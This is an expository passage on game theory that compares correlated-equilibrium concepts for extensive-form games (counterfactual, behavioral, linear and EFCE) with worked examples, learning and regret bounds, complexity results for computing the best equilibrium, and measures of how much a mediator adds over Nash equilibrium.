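Counterfactual deviations come from counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard learning algorithm for games such as poker. Morrill and colleagues introduced the corresponding equilibrium to describe how players behave when they use versions of that algorithm.

A matching game separates causal from counterfactual deviations. Player 1 privately picks a goal, Match or Differ, and then both players choose Heads or Tails at the same time. She gets 1 if she achieves her goal and −1 otherwise. Let player 2 get 0 whatever happens. (In the original he gets the opposite of her payoff, but he would then gain by disobeying the plan below.) The mediator picks one of two plans with equal probability:

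| Player 1's recommended goal | Player 1's recommended move | Player 2's recommended move | Player 1's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differ | Tails | Heads | 1 |
| Match | Heads | Tails | −1 |

In both plans, the mediator would advise player 1 to play Heads after Match and Tails after Differ. She gets 0 on average if she obeys. But if the mediator advises Match, she can infer that player 2 will play Tails. If she follows the advice about her goal but plays Tails after Match, she always wins. Her strategy is both a causal deviation and an action deviation.

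In a counterfactual deviation, she cannot use this clue. To play Tails after Match, she would have to choose Match whatever the mediator recommends. Player 2 would then be equally likely to play Heads or Tails, so she would still get 0 on average. The plan is therefore a counterfactual correlated equilibrium but not an EFCE.

In the upgrade game, by contrast, a player can gain by buying the upgrade and then following the advice about which event to attend. This is a counterfactual deviation and an action deviation, but not a causal one. In the one-player game where the mediator recommends Out twice, the player can gain only by changing both moves, so no action deviation is profitable.

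Some counterfactual equilibria are not even coarse correlated equilibria. In an example by Revan MacQueen, player 1 can stop and get 1, or continue. If she continues, she sees player 2 choose Left or Right, which does not affect her payoffs, and then picks an option worth 2 or one worth −2. The mediator tells her to stop and, if she continues anyway, to pick the option worth −2 after either Left or Right. It recommends Left and Right to player 2 equally often.

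Always continuing and picking the good option would give her 2. But a counterfactual deviation changes her moves along only one path, so she could pick the good option after Left or after Right, but not both. Her average would be 0, worse than stopping. The original 2021 version of the paper stated that ruling out counterfactual deviations also rules out constant ones, and Morrill and colleagues corrected this in 2022.

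The choice of which deviations to rule out affects what learning algorithms achieve in practice. Morrill and colleagues ran counterfactual regret minimisation on a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one player also predicts whether her opponent will play Rock. If the algorithm minimised regret for causal and action deviations, the possible gains from them would have kept shrinking, but they did not.

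### Is there one right list?

Morrill and colleagues conclude that no tractable concept subsumes all the others. In their comparison, an EFCE is always a coarse correlated equilibrium, but it may allow profitable action or counterfactual deviations. Ruling out action deviations does not rule out any of the other types, nor does ruling out counterfactual deviations. The strategic-form correlated equilibrium rules out all these deviations, but nobody knows an efficient way to compute one in a general game tree.

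This counts against choosing a definition simply because it is the strictest one we can compute. The lists rest on different assumptions about what a disobedient player can do, and those assumptions fit different situations. For example, a player can use an action deviation that relies on later advice only if the mediator keeps advising players who disobey.

The conclusion applies only to the concepts that Morrill and colleagues compared, though. A definition can rule out several types of deviation at once, as long as the resulting equilibrium is still computable. The behavioral correlated equilibrium does this.

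### Behavioral correlated equilibrium

In a behavioral deviation, a player hears the recommendation at every information set she reaches, even after she has disobeyed, and can respond to everything she has heard so far. Behavioral deviations include all constant, causal, action and counterfactual deviations. In a behavioral correlated equilibrium, no player can gain from any behavioral deviation, either at the start of the game or from any information set that the other players' strategies allow play to reach.

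As in the upgrade game, this much longer list excludes no EFCE outcomes. To convert an EFCE, Zhang and Sandholm take each strategy the mediator might draw for a player and find the information sets she could reach only by disobeying. For each one, they identify where she would have left the recommended path and replace the later advice with the best continuation, given what she knew when she left.

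This advice tells her nothing new, because it depends only on recommendations she has already seen. She has no reason to disobey it, because it is her best plan. A player who always obeys never sees the changes. Efficient algorithms for finding an EFCE already existed, so the conversion gave the first efficient algorithm for finding a behavioral correlated equilibrium.

Because the two concepts allow the same outcomes, the behavioral one cannot rule out the incumbent's threat to fight in the entry game. If the entrant always stays out, no deviation by the incumbent can bring play to the incumbent's information set, so the concept imposes no condition there.

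Learning a behavioral correlated equilibrium appears to be harder than computing one. A player at the last of ten successive two-way choices may have heard any of $2^9 = 512$ combinations of earlier recommendations if advice continues after disobedience. If advice stops at her first disobedience, there are only ten possibilities, because she either obeyed throughout or first disobeyed at one of the nine earlier choices.

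The known procedures for learning this equilibrium, including Hugh Zhang's, can therefore take time exponential in the size of the game tree. Zhang calls the concept "forgiving correlated equilibrium". An intermediate concept from 2022 lets a player disobey $K$ times before the advice stops, and the computation needed to learn it grows exponentially with $K$.

Players also cannot learn an EFCE and convert it as they go, because the conversion uses a best response to everything the other players do, including what they will do in later rounds. Zhang and Sandholm left open whether a faster learning procedure exists.

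### Linear deviations

A behavioral deviation uses only the recommendations at information sets the player has reached, while a linear deviation can also use those at other information sets.

We describe a strategy by a list of numbers, one for each move. Each number is the probability that the player makes that move and all her own earlier moves leading to it. For the student, the list is $(g_X, g_Y, b_X, b_Y)$, where $g_X$ is the probability that she sends X if she is good, $b_X$ the probability that she sends X if she is bad, and so on. A deviation is linear if every number in the list it produces is a weighted sum of the original numbers, with weights that do not depend on the strategy.

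All trigger deviations are linear. For example, "if you are bad and the mediator recommends X, send Y" turns the student's list into $(g_X, g_Y, 0, b_X+b_Y)$. But some linear deviations are not trigger deviations. One of them turns the list into $(g_X, g_Y, g_X, g_Y)$, so that the bad student copies the signal meant for the good one.

A *linear correlated equilibrium* is a distribution under which no player can gain from a linear deviation. *Polynomial-Time Linear-Swap Regret Minimization in Imperfect-Information Sequential Games* (2023) shows that every strategic-form correlated equilibrium is a linear correlated equilibrium, and that every linear correlated equilibrium is an EFCE. The paper also gives a procedure that lets players learn a linear correlated equilibrium efficiently.

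Zhang and colleagues show that linear deviations are exactly those available to a player who can question the mediator at any time. She asks what it would recommend at one information set, tells it which move she made there, and then asks about a later one. She can ask about information sets she hasn't reached in the actual game, and her questions can run ahead of play or lag behind it.

The password scheme is no longer an equilibrium when such questions are allowed. In *Breaking the Square-Root Barrier for Linear Swap Regret in Polyhedral Games*, Pollatos and Marchesi (2026) consider repeated play that cycles through the scheme's four equally likely plans. No trigger deviation would help the student, but copying the good student's signal would raise her average payoff from 3.5 to 5. The payoffs in a linear correlated equilibrium are therefore (0, 6), as they would be if she could open both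 envelopes.

The late coin toss in the opt-out game fails too. Before deciding whether to enter, player 1 can ask what the mediator would tell her to do next, and the answer reveals the result of the toss. She then stays out on tails, which raises her expected payoff from 4.5 to 5.

The linear and strategic-form concepts coincide in this game, so player 2 gets at most 3. Player 1's strategy amounts to a probability distribution over Out, Top and Bottom, and player 2's to one over Left and Right. *Efficient Learning and Computation of Linear Correlated Equilibrium in General Convex Games* (2024) notes that for strategies of this kind, linear deviations include every way of swapping one option for another.

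In both games, the stricter concept removes exactly the outcomes that the EFCE gained by delaying or hiding advice. A designer whose mediator can keep the envelopes shut loses these outcomes without any benefit, because the extra deviations are impossible. The stricter concept makes more sense for players who learn from experience. A player looking back can see all of her own past strategies, including what she would have done as the other type, and she has reason to regret not copying that behaviour if it would have raised her payoff.

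### Faster learning and longer lists

The efficient learning procedures for linear deviations have total regret that grows like $\sqrt T$ against arbitrary opponents. Pollatos and Marchesi improve this to $\log T$ for game trees in which all players use their procedure, because each player's strategy then changes slowly and recent payoffs predict the next ones well. The bound on average regret per round therefore shrinks like $(\log T)/T$ instead of $1/\sqrt T$. After a million rounds, these are about 0.000014 and 0.001, although both bounds also contain factors that depend on the game. Researchers had already reached the faster rate for trigger deviations in 2023, so ruling out the larger set of linear deviations no longer means a slower rate in $T$.

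Some deviations are not linear. Suppose a bad student sends X if the mediator's recommendations for her two types match, and Y otherwise. The new probability of sending X is $g_Xb_X+g_Yb_Y$, which contains products of the old probabilities. Only a longer list of allowed deviations would include this one, such as a list that allows polynomials of degree two.

*Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria at the Frontier of Tractability* (2025) gives efficient algorithms for computing and learning equilibria for lists of this kind, provided that the number of coefficients needed to describe a deviation grows only polynomially with the size of the game, as it does for polynomials of a fixed low degree. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) extends the computational result to approximate equilibria of games in which each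 player's payoff is concave in her own strategy.

The same paper shows that these improvements in learning cannot extend to a list of all deviations. It proves that a learner who wants low regret for every deviation may need a number of rounds exponential in the dimension of her strategy set to make her average regret small relative to that dimension. The best known methods reduce average regret after $T$ rounds roughly in proportion to $1/\log T$, so halving this regret means squaring the number of rounds. Pollatos and Marchesi cite a 2024 result that learning in game trees can also require more than polynomially many rounds.

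These limits apply to learning against arbitrary opponents. Another method might still find a strategic-form correlated equilibrium of a game tree efficiently, which Anagnostides and colleagues list as an open question.

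## How hard it is to compute correlated equilibria of a game tree

Learning procedures lead players to some equilibrium, but nobody chooses which one. Someone setting up a mediator would usually want the best equilibrium, such as the one with the highest total payoff. Finding the best equilibrium can be much harder than finding an arbitrary one.

For a payoff table, both tasks are easy because Aumann's inequalities form a linear program of moderate size. For a game tree, the same program needs a variable for every combination of complete strategies, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the size of the tree. An efficient algorithm must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the tree's size.

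Complexity theorists usually study the second task as a yes-or-no question, called the threshold problem, of whether the game has an equilibrium whose total payoff reaches a given target. NP is the class of problems for which a "yes" answer can be checked quickly with a short certificate. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so it has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. An NP-complete problem is both NP-hard and in NP.

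### Sequences instead of strategies

Most of the growth in the number of complete strategies comes from combining moves that never occur in the same play.

A sequence lists only a player's own moves on the way to some point in the tree. With perfect recall, only one sequence of her own moves leads to each information set, so the last move identifies the whole sequence. She therefore has one sequence for each move, plus the empty sequence $\varnothing$. A player with ten information sets and two moves at each has 21 sequences, compared with 1,024 strategies. With twenty such information sets, she has 41 sequences, compared with more than a million strategies.

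Let $x(\sigma)$ be the probability that a player's randomised strategy prescribes all the moves in the sequence $\sigma$. If $\sigma_I$ is the sequence that leads to her information set $I$, and $\sigma_I a$ adds the move $a$, then

$$x(\varnothing)=1,\qquad x(\sigma_I)=\sum_{a} x(\sigma_I a).$$

Any list of non-negative numbers that satisfies these equations describes a strategy, and the same lists define linear deviations. Game theorists call this description the sequence form, and it turns a two-player zero-sum game tree into a small linear program.

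### Correlation plans

A mediator needs joint probabilities. In a two-player game, a correlation plan $z$ assigns to each pair of sequences the probability $z(\sigma,\tau)$ that player 1's drawn strategy prescribes all of $\sigma$ and player 2's prescribes all of $\tau$. The plan must satisfy $z(\varnothing,\varnothing)=1$ and $z\ge 0$. It must also be consistent for each player, so for player 1's information sets $I$ and player 2's information sets $J$,

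$$z(\sigma_I,\tau)=\sum_{a} z(\sigma_I a,\tau),\qquad z(\sigma,\tau_J)=\sum_{b} z(\sigma,\tau_J b).$$

For example, in the opt-out game with a late coin toss, "In, then Bottom" with Left has probability 1/2, and so does "In, then Top" with Right. By the first equation, "In" with Left has probability 1/2 + 0 = 1/2.

Von Stengel and Forges use only relevant pairs of sequences, in which one sequence is empty or the last information sets of the two sequences lie on a common path through the tree. These pairs are enough to calculate the payoffs from obeying and disobeying recommendations in an EFCE.

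In a two-player game without chance moves, every solution of the consistency equations comes from an actual distribution over strategies. The mediator can construct one by working down the tree. At player 1's information set $I$, it recommends $a$ with probability $z(\sigma_I a,\tau)/z(\sigma_I,\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the sequence it has already drawn for player 2 on the way to $I$. Only one such sequence matters, because player 1's moves before $I$ are fixed and, without chance, only player 2's moves could lead to different paths through $I$.

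The obedience conditions are also short. Suppose player 1 is at $I$ and her envelope contains $a$. Her payoff from obeying, weighted by probability, is the sum of $u_1(\ell)\,z(\sigma_\ell,\tau_\ell)$ over the endpoints $\ell$ beyond $a$, where $\sigma_\ell$ and $\tau_\ell$ are the sequences that lead to $\ell$. If she plays $b$ instead, player 2's moves still depend on her having received $a$, so her payoff is

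$$W(b)=\sum_{\ell}u_1(\ell)\,z(\sigma_I a,\tau_\ell)+\sum_{K}w(K),\qquad w(K)\ge W(c)\ \text{ for every move } c \text{ at } K.$$

Here $\ell$ runs over the endpoints she reaches after $b$ without moving again, and $K$ over the information sets where she might move next. The variable $w(K)$ represents her best payoff from $K$ onwards. The obedience condition requires that obeying give her at least $W(b)$ for every alternative $b$. The value of $w(K)$ can safely exceed her true best payoff, because this only makes the condition stricter.

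Because everything here is linear and of polynomial size, a linear program finds the best EFCE in polynomial time in two-player games with perfect recall and no chance moves. This is von Stengel and Forges's first theorem. This approach does not work for strategic-form correlated equilibria. A player who knows her whole strategy can react to all of it, so the obedience conditions would need separate weights for each of her strategies.

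### What a chance move breaks

With a chance move, the consistency equations can have solutions that no mediator could implement. The game between the student and the professor can show this, since chance picks her type first. In the table below, each entry is the supposed probability that the student's envelope for one type and the professor's envelope for one signal have the stated contents:

| | After X: accept | After X: refuse | After Y: accept | After Y: refuse |
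|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Good: send X** | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Good: send Y** | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| **Bad: send X** | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| **Bad: send Y** | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The table satisfies every consistency equation. For example, "Good: send X" has total probability 1/2 whether we add up the two entries for the professor's first envelope or those for his second.

Each pair of envelopes can be filled this way on its own, but all four cannot be filled this way together. Suppose the good student's envelope contains X. Both of the professor's envelopes must then contain "accept". The first "accept" means the bad student's envelope contains X, and the second means it contains Y, which is a contradiction. If the good student's envelope contains Y, both of the professor's envelopes must contain "refuse", and the same contradiction follows.

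The problem would disappear if the student chose her own type instead, because the mediator would recommend one type and only that type's envelope would matter to a student who obeyed.

Chance moves that both players see also leave the equations sufficient, because information sets that follow different outcomes never lie on the same path. Farina and Sandholm proved in 2020 that the equations are sufficient in a somewhat larger class of two-player games, which they call triangle-free. These games exclude the pattern of connections between information sets that makes the table above possible.

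### Finding the best equilibrium can mean solving a logic puzzle

Von Stengel and Forges's second theorem is that in two-player games with chance moves, it is NP-hard to find the best strategic-form correlated equilibrium, the best EFCE or the best AFCE. A better set of equations is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

The proof turns a logical formula into a game. The satisfiability problem asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause of a formula true, and it is a standard NP-complete problem. Cheval and colleagues use a formula with three clauses to illustrate a related construction:

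$$x\ \wedge\ (\bar x\vee y)\ \wedge\ (\bar x\vee\bar y).$$

The first clause requires $x$ to be true. The second then requires $y$ to be true and the third requires $y$ to be false, so the formula is not satisfiable.

In the game, chance picks a clause uniformly at random and shows it to player 1. She picks a literal from it, such as $\bar x$. Player 2 learns only which variable the literal contains and declares that variable true or false. Both players get 1 if his declaration makes the literal true and 0 otherwise.

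Player 2's strategy is a truth value for each variable. If the formula is satisfiable, he can use values that satisfy it while player 1 always picks a true literal, and both players get 1 for certain. This is already a Nash equilibrium. In the example, any values leave at least one clause false, so no pair of strategies, or mixture of pairs, gives the players more than 2/3 each. An algorithm that found the best equilibrium under any of the definitions would therefore reveal whether the formula is satisfiable.

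The problem is hard because player 2's truth values have to work for every clause that chance might pick. A mediator with a memory would avoid this, because player 1 could tell it which clause came up, and it could then recommend a literal to her and the matching truth value to player 2. Zhang and Sandholm showed in 2022 that the best communication equilibrium of a game tree can be found in polynomial time. They attribute the hardness of the other concepts to the fact that the mediator forgets what it learns from one player when it advises another.

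### Replacing chance with a player

According to von Stengel and Forges's third theorem, finding the best strategic-form correlated equilibrium is NP-hard, even in two-player games without chance moves. Their first theorem implies that finding the best EFCE in such games is not NP-hard unless P = NP.

A small guessing game can replace the chance move with a player's move. Player 1 now picks the clause as well as the literal. Before player 2 learns the variable, he guesses which clause she picked. He gets 1 if he guesses right and another 1 if the literal is true. Player 1 gets 1 if he guesses wrong, whether or not the literal is true. Their payoffs sum to 2 when the literal is true and 1 when it is false.

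If the formula is satisfiable, a total of 2 is possible. Player 1 picks each clause equally often and names a true literal in it, while player 2 guesses at random and declares values that satisfy the formula. Neither can gain by deviating.

A strategic-form correlated equilibrium of the unsatisfiable example cannot give a total of 2. If it did, the literal would always be true. Player 2 sees all his truth values in advance, and they would rule out at least one clause. If both values are "true", for example, player 1 cannot have picked the third clause. Player 2 could then guess correctly at least half the time. But in equilibrium he cannot be right more than one time in three, because player 1 can limit him to that by picking the clause at random. Player 2 would therefore gain by ignoring the recommended guess, so this would not be an equilibrium.

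In an EFCE, player 2 guesses before he opens any envelope containing a truth value. The mediator can draw a clause, a literal from it and an independent guess, then put the matching truth value in the envelope for the literal's variable. Because the mediator no longer needs truth values that satisfy every clause, the total payoff is 2 for any formula, and the best EFCE cannot be used to determine whether the formula is satisfiable.

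Von Stengel and Forges left the corresponding question about the AFCE open. Cheval and colleagues proved that the AFCE threshold problem is NP-complete even with two players and no chance moves. In the game they use for the proof, player 1 can either stop at once, with payoffs (−1, 2), or pick a clause and then a literal. Player 2 again sees only the variable. The payoffs are (−1, 2) if the literal is true and (0, 0) if it is false.

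If the formula is satisfiable, the mediator can recommend that player 1 stop, and that she name a true literal in any clause she might pick. If the agent making the first move picks a clause instead of stopping, she still gets −1, because a second agent then names the true literal. A player who controlled both moves could often get 0 by naming a false literal. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the recommended literal in some clause is false, so even the first agent alone can gain by picking that clause. The AFCE allows more outcomes than the EFCE, but its best outcome is harder to find in this class of games.

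### Finding one EFCE and searching for the best

In 2008, Wan Huang and Bernhard von Stengel gave a polynomial-time algorithm that finds one EFCE in any game tree with perfect recall, including games with chance moves and any number of players. Like the later algorithm for perfect EFCEs, it uses a dual method that relies on an equilibrium always existing. An equilibrium that meets a target payoff may not exist, and the algorithm may have to search for the combination of strategies with the highest payoff. In the satisfiability game, that search is as hard as solving the formula.

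Finding the best equilibrium can still be practical if players have little private information. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Extensive-Form Games*, treat the mediator as an extra player who must choose good advice but forgets what it has observed about the others. They add decision points so that this player no longer forgets, and then solve a linear program.

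The size of that program depends mainly on a number $k$, which roughly measures how much the players know that is not public. If $b$ is the largest number of moves at any point and $d$ is the depth of the tree, the bounds are as follows, apart from factors polynomial in the size of the tree:

| Concept | Bound | Value for $b=2$, $d=10$, $k=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| EFCE | $(bd)^k$ | 8,000 |
| Extensive-form coarse | $(b+d-1)^k$ | 1,331 |
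| Strategic-form coarse | $(b+1)^k$ | 27 |

The exponential part depends on the depth only if players can disobey during the game. Zhang and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can remove this dependence for the EFCE or the extensive-form coarse equilibrium. With two players and public chance moves, their program has polynomial size for all three concepts.

When $k$ is large, they instead use column generation, which starts with a few correlated plans and repeatedly adds ones that could improve the result. It has poor worst-case guarantees, but in almost all their test games it was faster than the previous version, sometimes more than a hundred times faster.

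### How many strategies the best plan needs

For the EFCE and its coarse and agent-form variants, a mediator can always achieve the best payoffs by mixing a modest number of strategy combinations. Cheval and colleagues used this in 2025 to prove that the threshold problems for these equilibria are in NP. Since the problems were already known to be NP-hard, they are NP-complete.

Their argument for the EFCE starts with a list of the probabilities that matter. For each endpoint, the list includes the probability that the players' recommendations lead there, and the probabilities that determine how often a player would get there after disobeying a particular recommendation. If the list contains $R$ numbers, each combination of complete strategies corresponds to a point with $R$ coordinates, and a mediator's plan corresponds to a weighted average of such points. By Carathéodory's theorem, any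 such average is also a weighted average of at most $R+1$ of the points. Since $R$ is polynomial in the size of the tree, the combinations corresponding to those points can serve as a short certificate. A linear program then finds their probabilities and checks that no player gains by disobeying.

The best strategic-form correlated equilibrium has no such short description. Cheval and colleagues use a formula with variables $x_1,\dots,x_n$ to construct games in which this equilibrium must mix exponentially many combinations. One player assigns a truth value to each variable, and chance selects one of several small tests to run on that player. One test checks whether another player can name a part of the formula that these values make true.

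Each variable $x_i$ also has its own player. In some tests, she must repeat the value of an earlier variable, and in another she may bet on the value of $x_i$ at even odds. The target payoff requires her to answer correctly and never bet. Since she receives her complete strategy in advance, she knows all the earlier values from her advice for the repetition tests when she decides whether to bet. She will refrain only if $x_i$ is still equally likely to be true or false given those values. The mediator must therefore use all $2^n$ assignments equally often, and there are more than a billion of them for 30 variables.

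The target is reachable only if the formula is true for every assignment. Removing the bets on some variables lets the mediator choose their values, and the game then encodes statements such as "for every $x_1$ there is an $x_2$ such that…". Deciding whether such statements are true is among the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. An EFCE mediator avoids this because a player offered a bet has not opened the envelopes for the repetition tests.

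The construction uses chance moves and many players. Cheval and colleagues at first stated that it also worked without chance moves, but withdrew the claim after finding a gap in the argument.

Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*, report that Florian Horn has since strengthened the result by showing that the threshold problem is EXPTIME-complete for games with chance moves. In the worst case, then, no algorithm is fundamentally faster than writing out the exponentially large payoff table and solving its linear program. Some EXPTIME problems provably need more than polynomial time, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for the threshold problem even if P = NP.

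In a payoff table, the best correlated equilibrium takes polynomial time to find, while the threshold problem for Nash equilibria is NP-complete with two players. But in a general game tree, the Nash problem is easier than the problem for strategic-form correlated equilibria, unless PSPACE equals EXPTIME. The Nash problem is only as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, which is in PSPACE. Nash players randomise independently, so a short list of behaviour probabilities can describe what they do.

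### Finding one strategic-form correlated equilibrium

Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a strategic-form correlated equilibrium of a game tree. The task is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium, since every Nash equilibrium is also a strategic-form correlated equilibrium, but it may be easier.

PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, and finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player payoff table is among the hardest of them. With three or more players, exact Nash equilibria may require irrational probabilities, which puts the problem in a different class called FIXP. The 2026 paper by Cheval and colleagues shows that finding an exact strategic-form correlated equilibrium is in PPAD for any number of players. Their algorithm has four steps:

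1. Find an approximate Nash equilibrium with an extremely small error. This is the only step that may take more than polynomial time.
2. Rewrite each player's behaviour as a mixture of a few complete strategies.
3. Choose a small set of strategy combinations, with probabilities that leave the gain from every possible deviation unchanged.
4. Use a linear program to adjust those probabilities until no deviation is profitable.

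The last step works because, for any set of combinations this small, the lowest achievable gain from deviating is either exactly zero or larger than a certain tiny number. The first step makes the error smaller than that number, so a gain of zero must be achievable.

The result mixes at most $1+\sum_i d_i(d_i+1)$ combinations of strategies, where $d_i$ is the number of moves at each of player $i$'s information sets minus one, summed over those sets. If two players each have ten information sets with two moves, there are more than a million combinations, but 221 are enough. The exponential mixtures in the previous construction are needed only for the best equilibrium.

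Cheval and colleagues also show that the problem is PPAD-complete for two players if the answer can mix at most $(d_1+1)(d_2+1)$ combinations. In the proof, a public coin toss selects either an ordinary two-player game or a matching game with $m$ labels, in which player 1 wants the labels to match and player 2 wants them to differ. In equilibrium, neither player can predict anything about the other's label, which requires mixing at least $m^2$ combinations.

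If the ordinary game has two actions per player, $m$ is 64, and the matching game uses at least 4,096 of the 4,225 combinations allowed. This leaves so little room for coordination that the players' choices in the ordinary game are almost independent and form an approximate Nash equilibrium. Without the limit, the players could coordinate more, and the argument would fail. Whether the unrestricted problem is PPAD-hard remains open.

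*The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* explains why this is hard to settle. Correlated equilibria form a convex set, and Anagnostides and colleagues know of no technique for proving PPAD-hardness that works with convex sets of solutions.

They do prove hardness for some games that are not finite trees. Suppose player 1 wants to choose a point close to player 2's, and player 2 wants to choose a point close to $f(x)$, where $x$ is player 1's point. In a Nash equilibrium, both choose a fixed point of $f$, a point that $f$ doesn't move. In a correlated equilibrium, each of player 1's points need only be an average of points that $f$ produces from the others. If $f$ rotates the plane by a third of a turn, the corners of an equilateral triangle centered on the point of rotation satisfy this condition, even though none of them is a fixed point.

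Anagnostides and colleagues overcome this by combining several copies of $f$ that move points by different fractions of the full distance. The same pattern of averages must work for all the copies, which is possible with a small set of points only if $f$ barely moves one of those points. Finding an approximate correlated equilibrium of such a game is therefore PPAD-hard for any fixed polynomial limit on the number of combinations, if the required accuracy is high enough for that limit. They leave the question open for game trees.

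### Accepting a small error

In an approximate equilibrium, a player may gain up to $\varepsilon$ by deviating. *The complexity of approximate (coarse) correlated equilibrium for incomplete information games* notes that researchers had long conjectured that strategic-form correlated equilibria are intractable to compute. Algorithms published in 2024 can still find approximate ones in polynomial time for any fixed $\varepsilon$, but their running time grows exponentially in $1/\varepsilon$, which makes high accuracy impractical.

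*Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) gives a faster algorithm for games with a fixed number of stages in which everyone sees the current state. For a fixed number of players, its running time is polynomial in both the size of the game and $1/\varepsilon$.

The natural method of solving the last stage first and working backwards does not always give a correlated equilibrium. In the opt-out game, it would lead to entry followed by a fair coin toss, which is not an equilibrium if player 1 knows her whole strategy before she enters.

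The solution is to use a *constant-expectation* correlated equilibrium at each stage, in which a player expects the same payoff whatever she is told to do. The algorithm tries many values for this payoff and solves a linear program for each. It then draws the recommendations for different states independently, so a player learns nothing about her expected payoff in later states from the advice she gets for them.

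This works because players who see the state can treat the rest of the game as a separate problem, which is often impossible in a tree with private information. Anagnostides and colleagues leave open whether an equally fast approximation exists even for two-player game trees.

The table below compares the concepts for exact equilibria. The last column allows any number of players and chance moves.

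| Concept | Finding one equilibrium | Best one: two players, no chance | Best one: general game trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | PPAD-complete with two players, FIXP-complete with more | NP-complete | As hard as solving polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers |
| Strategic-form correlated equilibrium | In PPAD; whether it is easier is open | NP-hard | EXPTIME-complete |
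| EFCE | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| AFCE | Polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Coarse equilibria (strategic-form and extensive-form) | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Communication equilibrium | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |

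## How much correlation improves on Nash equilibrium, with and without a mediator

The best correlated equilibrium of a game tree can be hard to compute, and using it requires a mediator everyone trusts. Whether it is worth the trouble depends on how much the players gain over Nash equilibrium, whether they would follow the mediator's advice, and whether talking to each other could replace the mediator.

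### Measuring the gain

The most common measure is the highest total payoff in any equilibrium of a given kind. Another is the highest payoff that any such equilibrium gives its worst-off player.

*On the Value of Correlation* (Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2008) uses the first measure to define two ratios for one-shot games. The *mediation value* is the highest total payoff in a correlated equilibrium divided by the highest total payoff in a Nash equilibrium. The *enforcement value* is the highest total payoff anywhere in the payoff table divided by the highest total payoff in a correlated equilibrium, so it measures how much the players lose because the mediator can only advise them.

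In Aumann's 3-by-3 game, the best Nash equilibrium total is 28/3. The plan that gives each player 5.25 in the game of chicken is also a correlated equilibrium here, with a total of 10.5. No correlated equilibrium has a higher total, so the mediation value is 10.5 ÷ (28/3) = 9/8. The largest total in the table is 12, so the enforcement value is 12/10.5 = 8/7.

Ashlagi and colleagues prove that the mediation value can approach but never exceed 4/3 when two players have two actions each. It has no upper limit if one of them has a third action or there is a third player. The enforcement value has no upper limit even in two-by-two games. In Aumann's prisoner's dilemma, for example, every correlated equilibrium gives a total of 2, however much a lone defector would get.

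They also study congestion games, in which each player picks a facility, such as a road, and her payoff depends on how many others pick it. With two players and payoffs that never rise with crowding, a mediator does not raise the best total payoff in equilibrium. With three players and two facilities, the mediation value has no upper limit. With two facilities whose payoffs fall linearly as more players pick them, the mediation value is at most about 1.618 for any number of players, but the largest value they found in an example was 9/8.

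These ratios make sense only when no payoff is negative, and they depend on where zero is set. Adding 100 to every payoff in Aumann's game brings both ratios close to 1 without changing anyone's incentives.

They also assume a mediator who picks the best equilibrium. *The Price of Mediation* (2014) instead compares the worst correlated equilibrium with the worst Nash equilibrium, because real mediators may be inept or self-interested. Ashlagi and colleagues use a version of chicken in which two cautious players get 4 each, two bold players get nothing, and a bold player facing a cautious one gets 5 while the cautious one gets 1. The worst Nash equilibrium has an expected total of 5. A bad mediator could recommend bold play to both players, only the first, or only the second, each with probability 1/3. A player told to be bold expects 2.5 from either action, so both players are willing to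 obey, and their expected total is only 4.

### The worked games compared

The table below applies both measures to the earlier examples. Each row compares Nash equilibrium with a concept that improves on it. The highest total payoff and the highest payoff for the worst-off player may come from different equilibria.

| Game | Concept | Best total: Nash | Best total: correlated | Worst-off player: Nash | Worst-off player: correlated |
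|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann's 3-by-3 game | Correlated equilibrium | 9.33 | 10.5 | 4.67 | 5.25 |
| Opt-out game | Autonomous or EFCE | 9 | 9 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Signalling game, two signals | EFCE | 6 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Coin-guessing game | Communication | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Hidden choice of Top or Bottom | Bayes | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Moulin and Vial's game | Coarse | 6 | 9 | 3 | 4.5 |

Two of these entries come from new plans. In the game with the hidden choice, an all-knowing mediator can always recommend Top to player 1 and then Left to player 2, switching to Right if player 1 disobeys. This plan gives both players 2. In Moulin and Vial's game, the mediator can drop (Top, Left) from the earlier plan and toss a fair coin to choose between (Middle, Centre) and (Bottom, Right). This gives each player 4.5, and no fixed action would give either of them more than 3.5.

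In the opt-out game, the late coin toss raises the worst-off player's payoff by half without raising the total. Every other game in the table has a higher total with a mediator, so comparing only totals would miss the benefit in this one. Sometimes a public coin toss is enough for this kind of gain. When the second stage of the opt-out game is played on its own, tossing a coin to choose between the two pure Nash equilibria raises the worst-off player's payoff from 2 to 4.5, because each player has an equal chance of getting the better deal.

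When a mediator passes on information, the ratio of the players' total to the best Nash total can be arbitrarily large. If a die with $N$ equally likely faces replaces the coin in the coin-guessing game, the best Nash total falls to $2/N$, but the players can still get a total of 2 with a mediator who receives reports, which is $N$ times as much.

### Two sources of gain in sequential play

Some of these gains are impossible in a one-shot game because they depend on when a player learns something or on her situation when she learns it.

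One source of gains over Nash equilibrium is coordination after players have committed, as with the late coin toss in the opt-out game. The mediator can use outcomes that a player would have avoided if she had known about them in advance, provided that other outcomes compensate for them and she can no longer withdraw.

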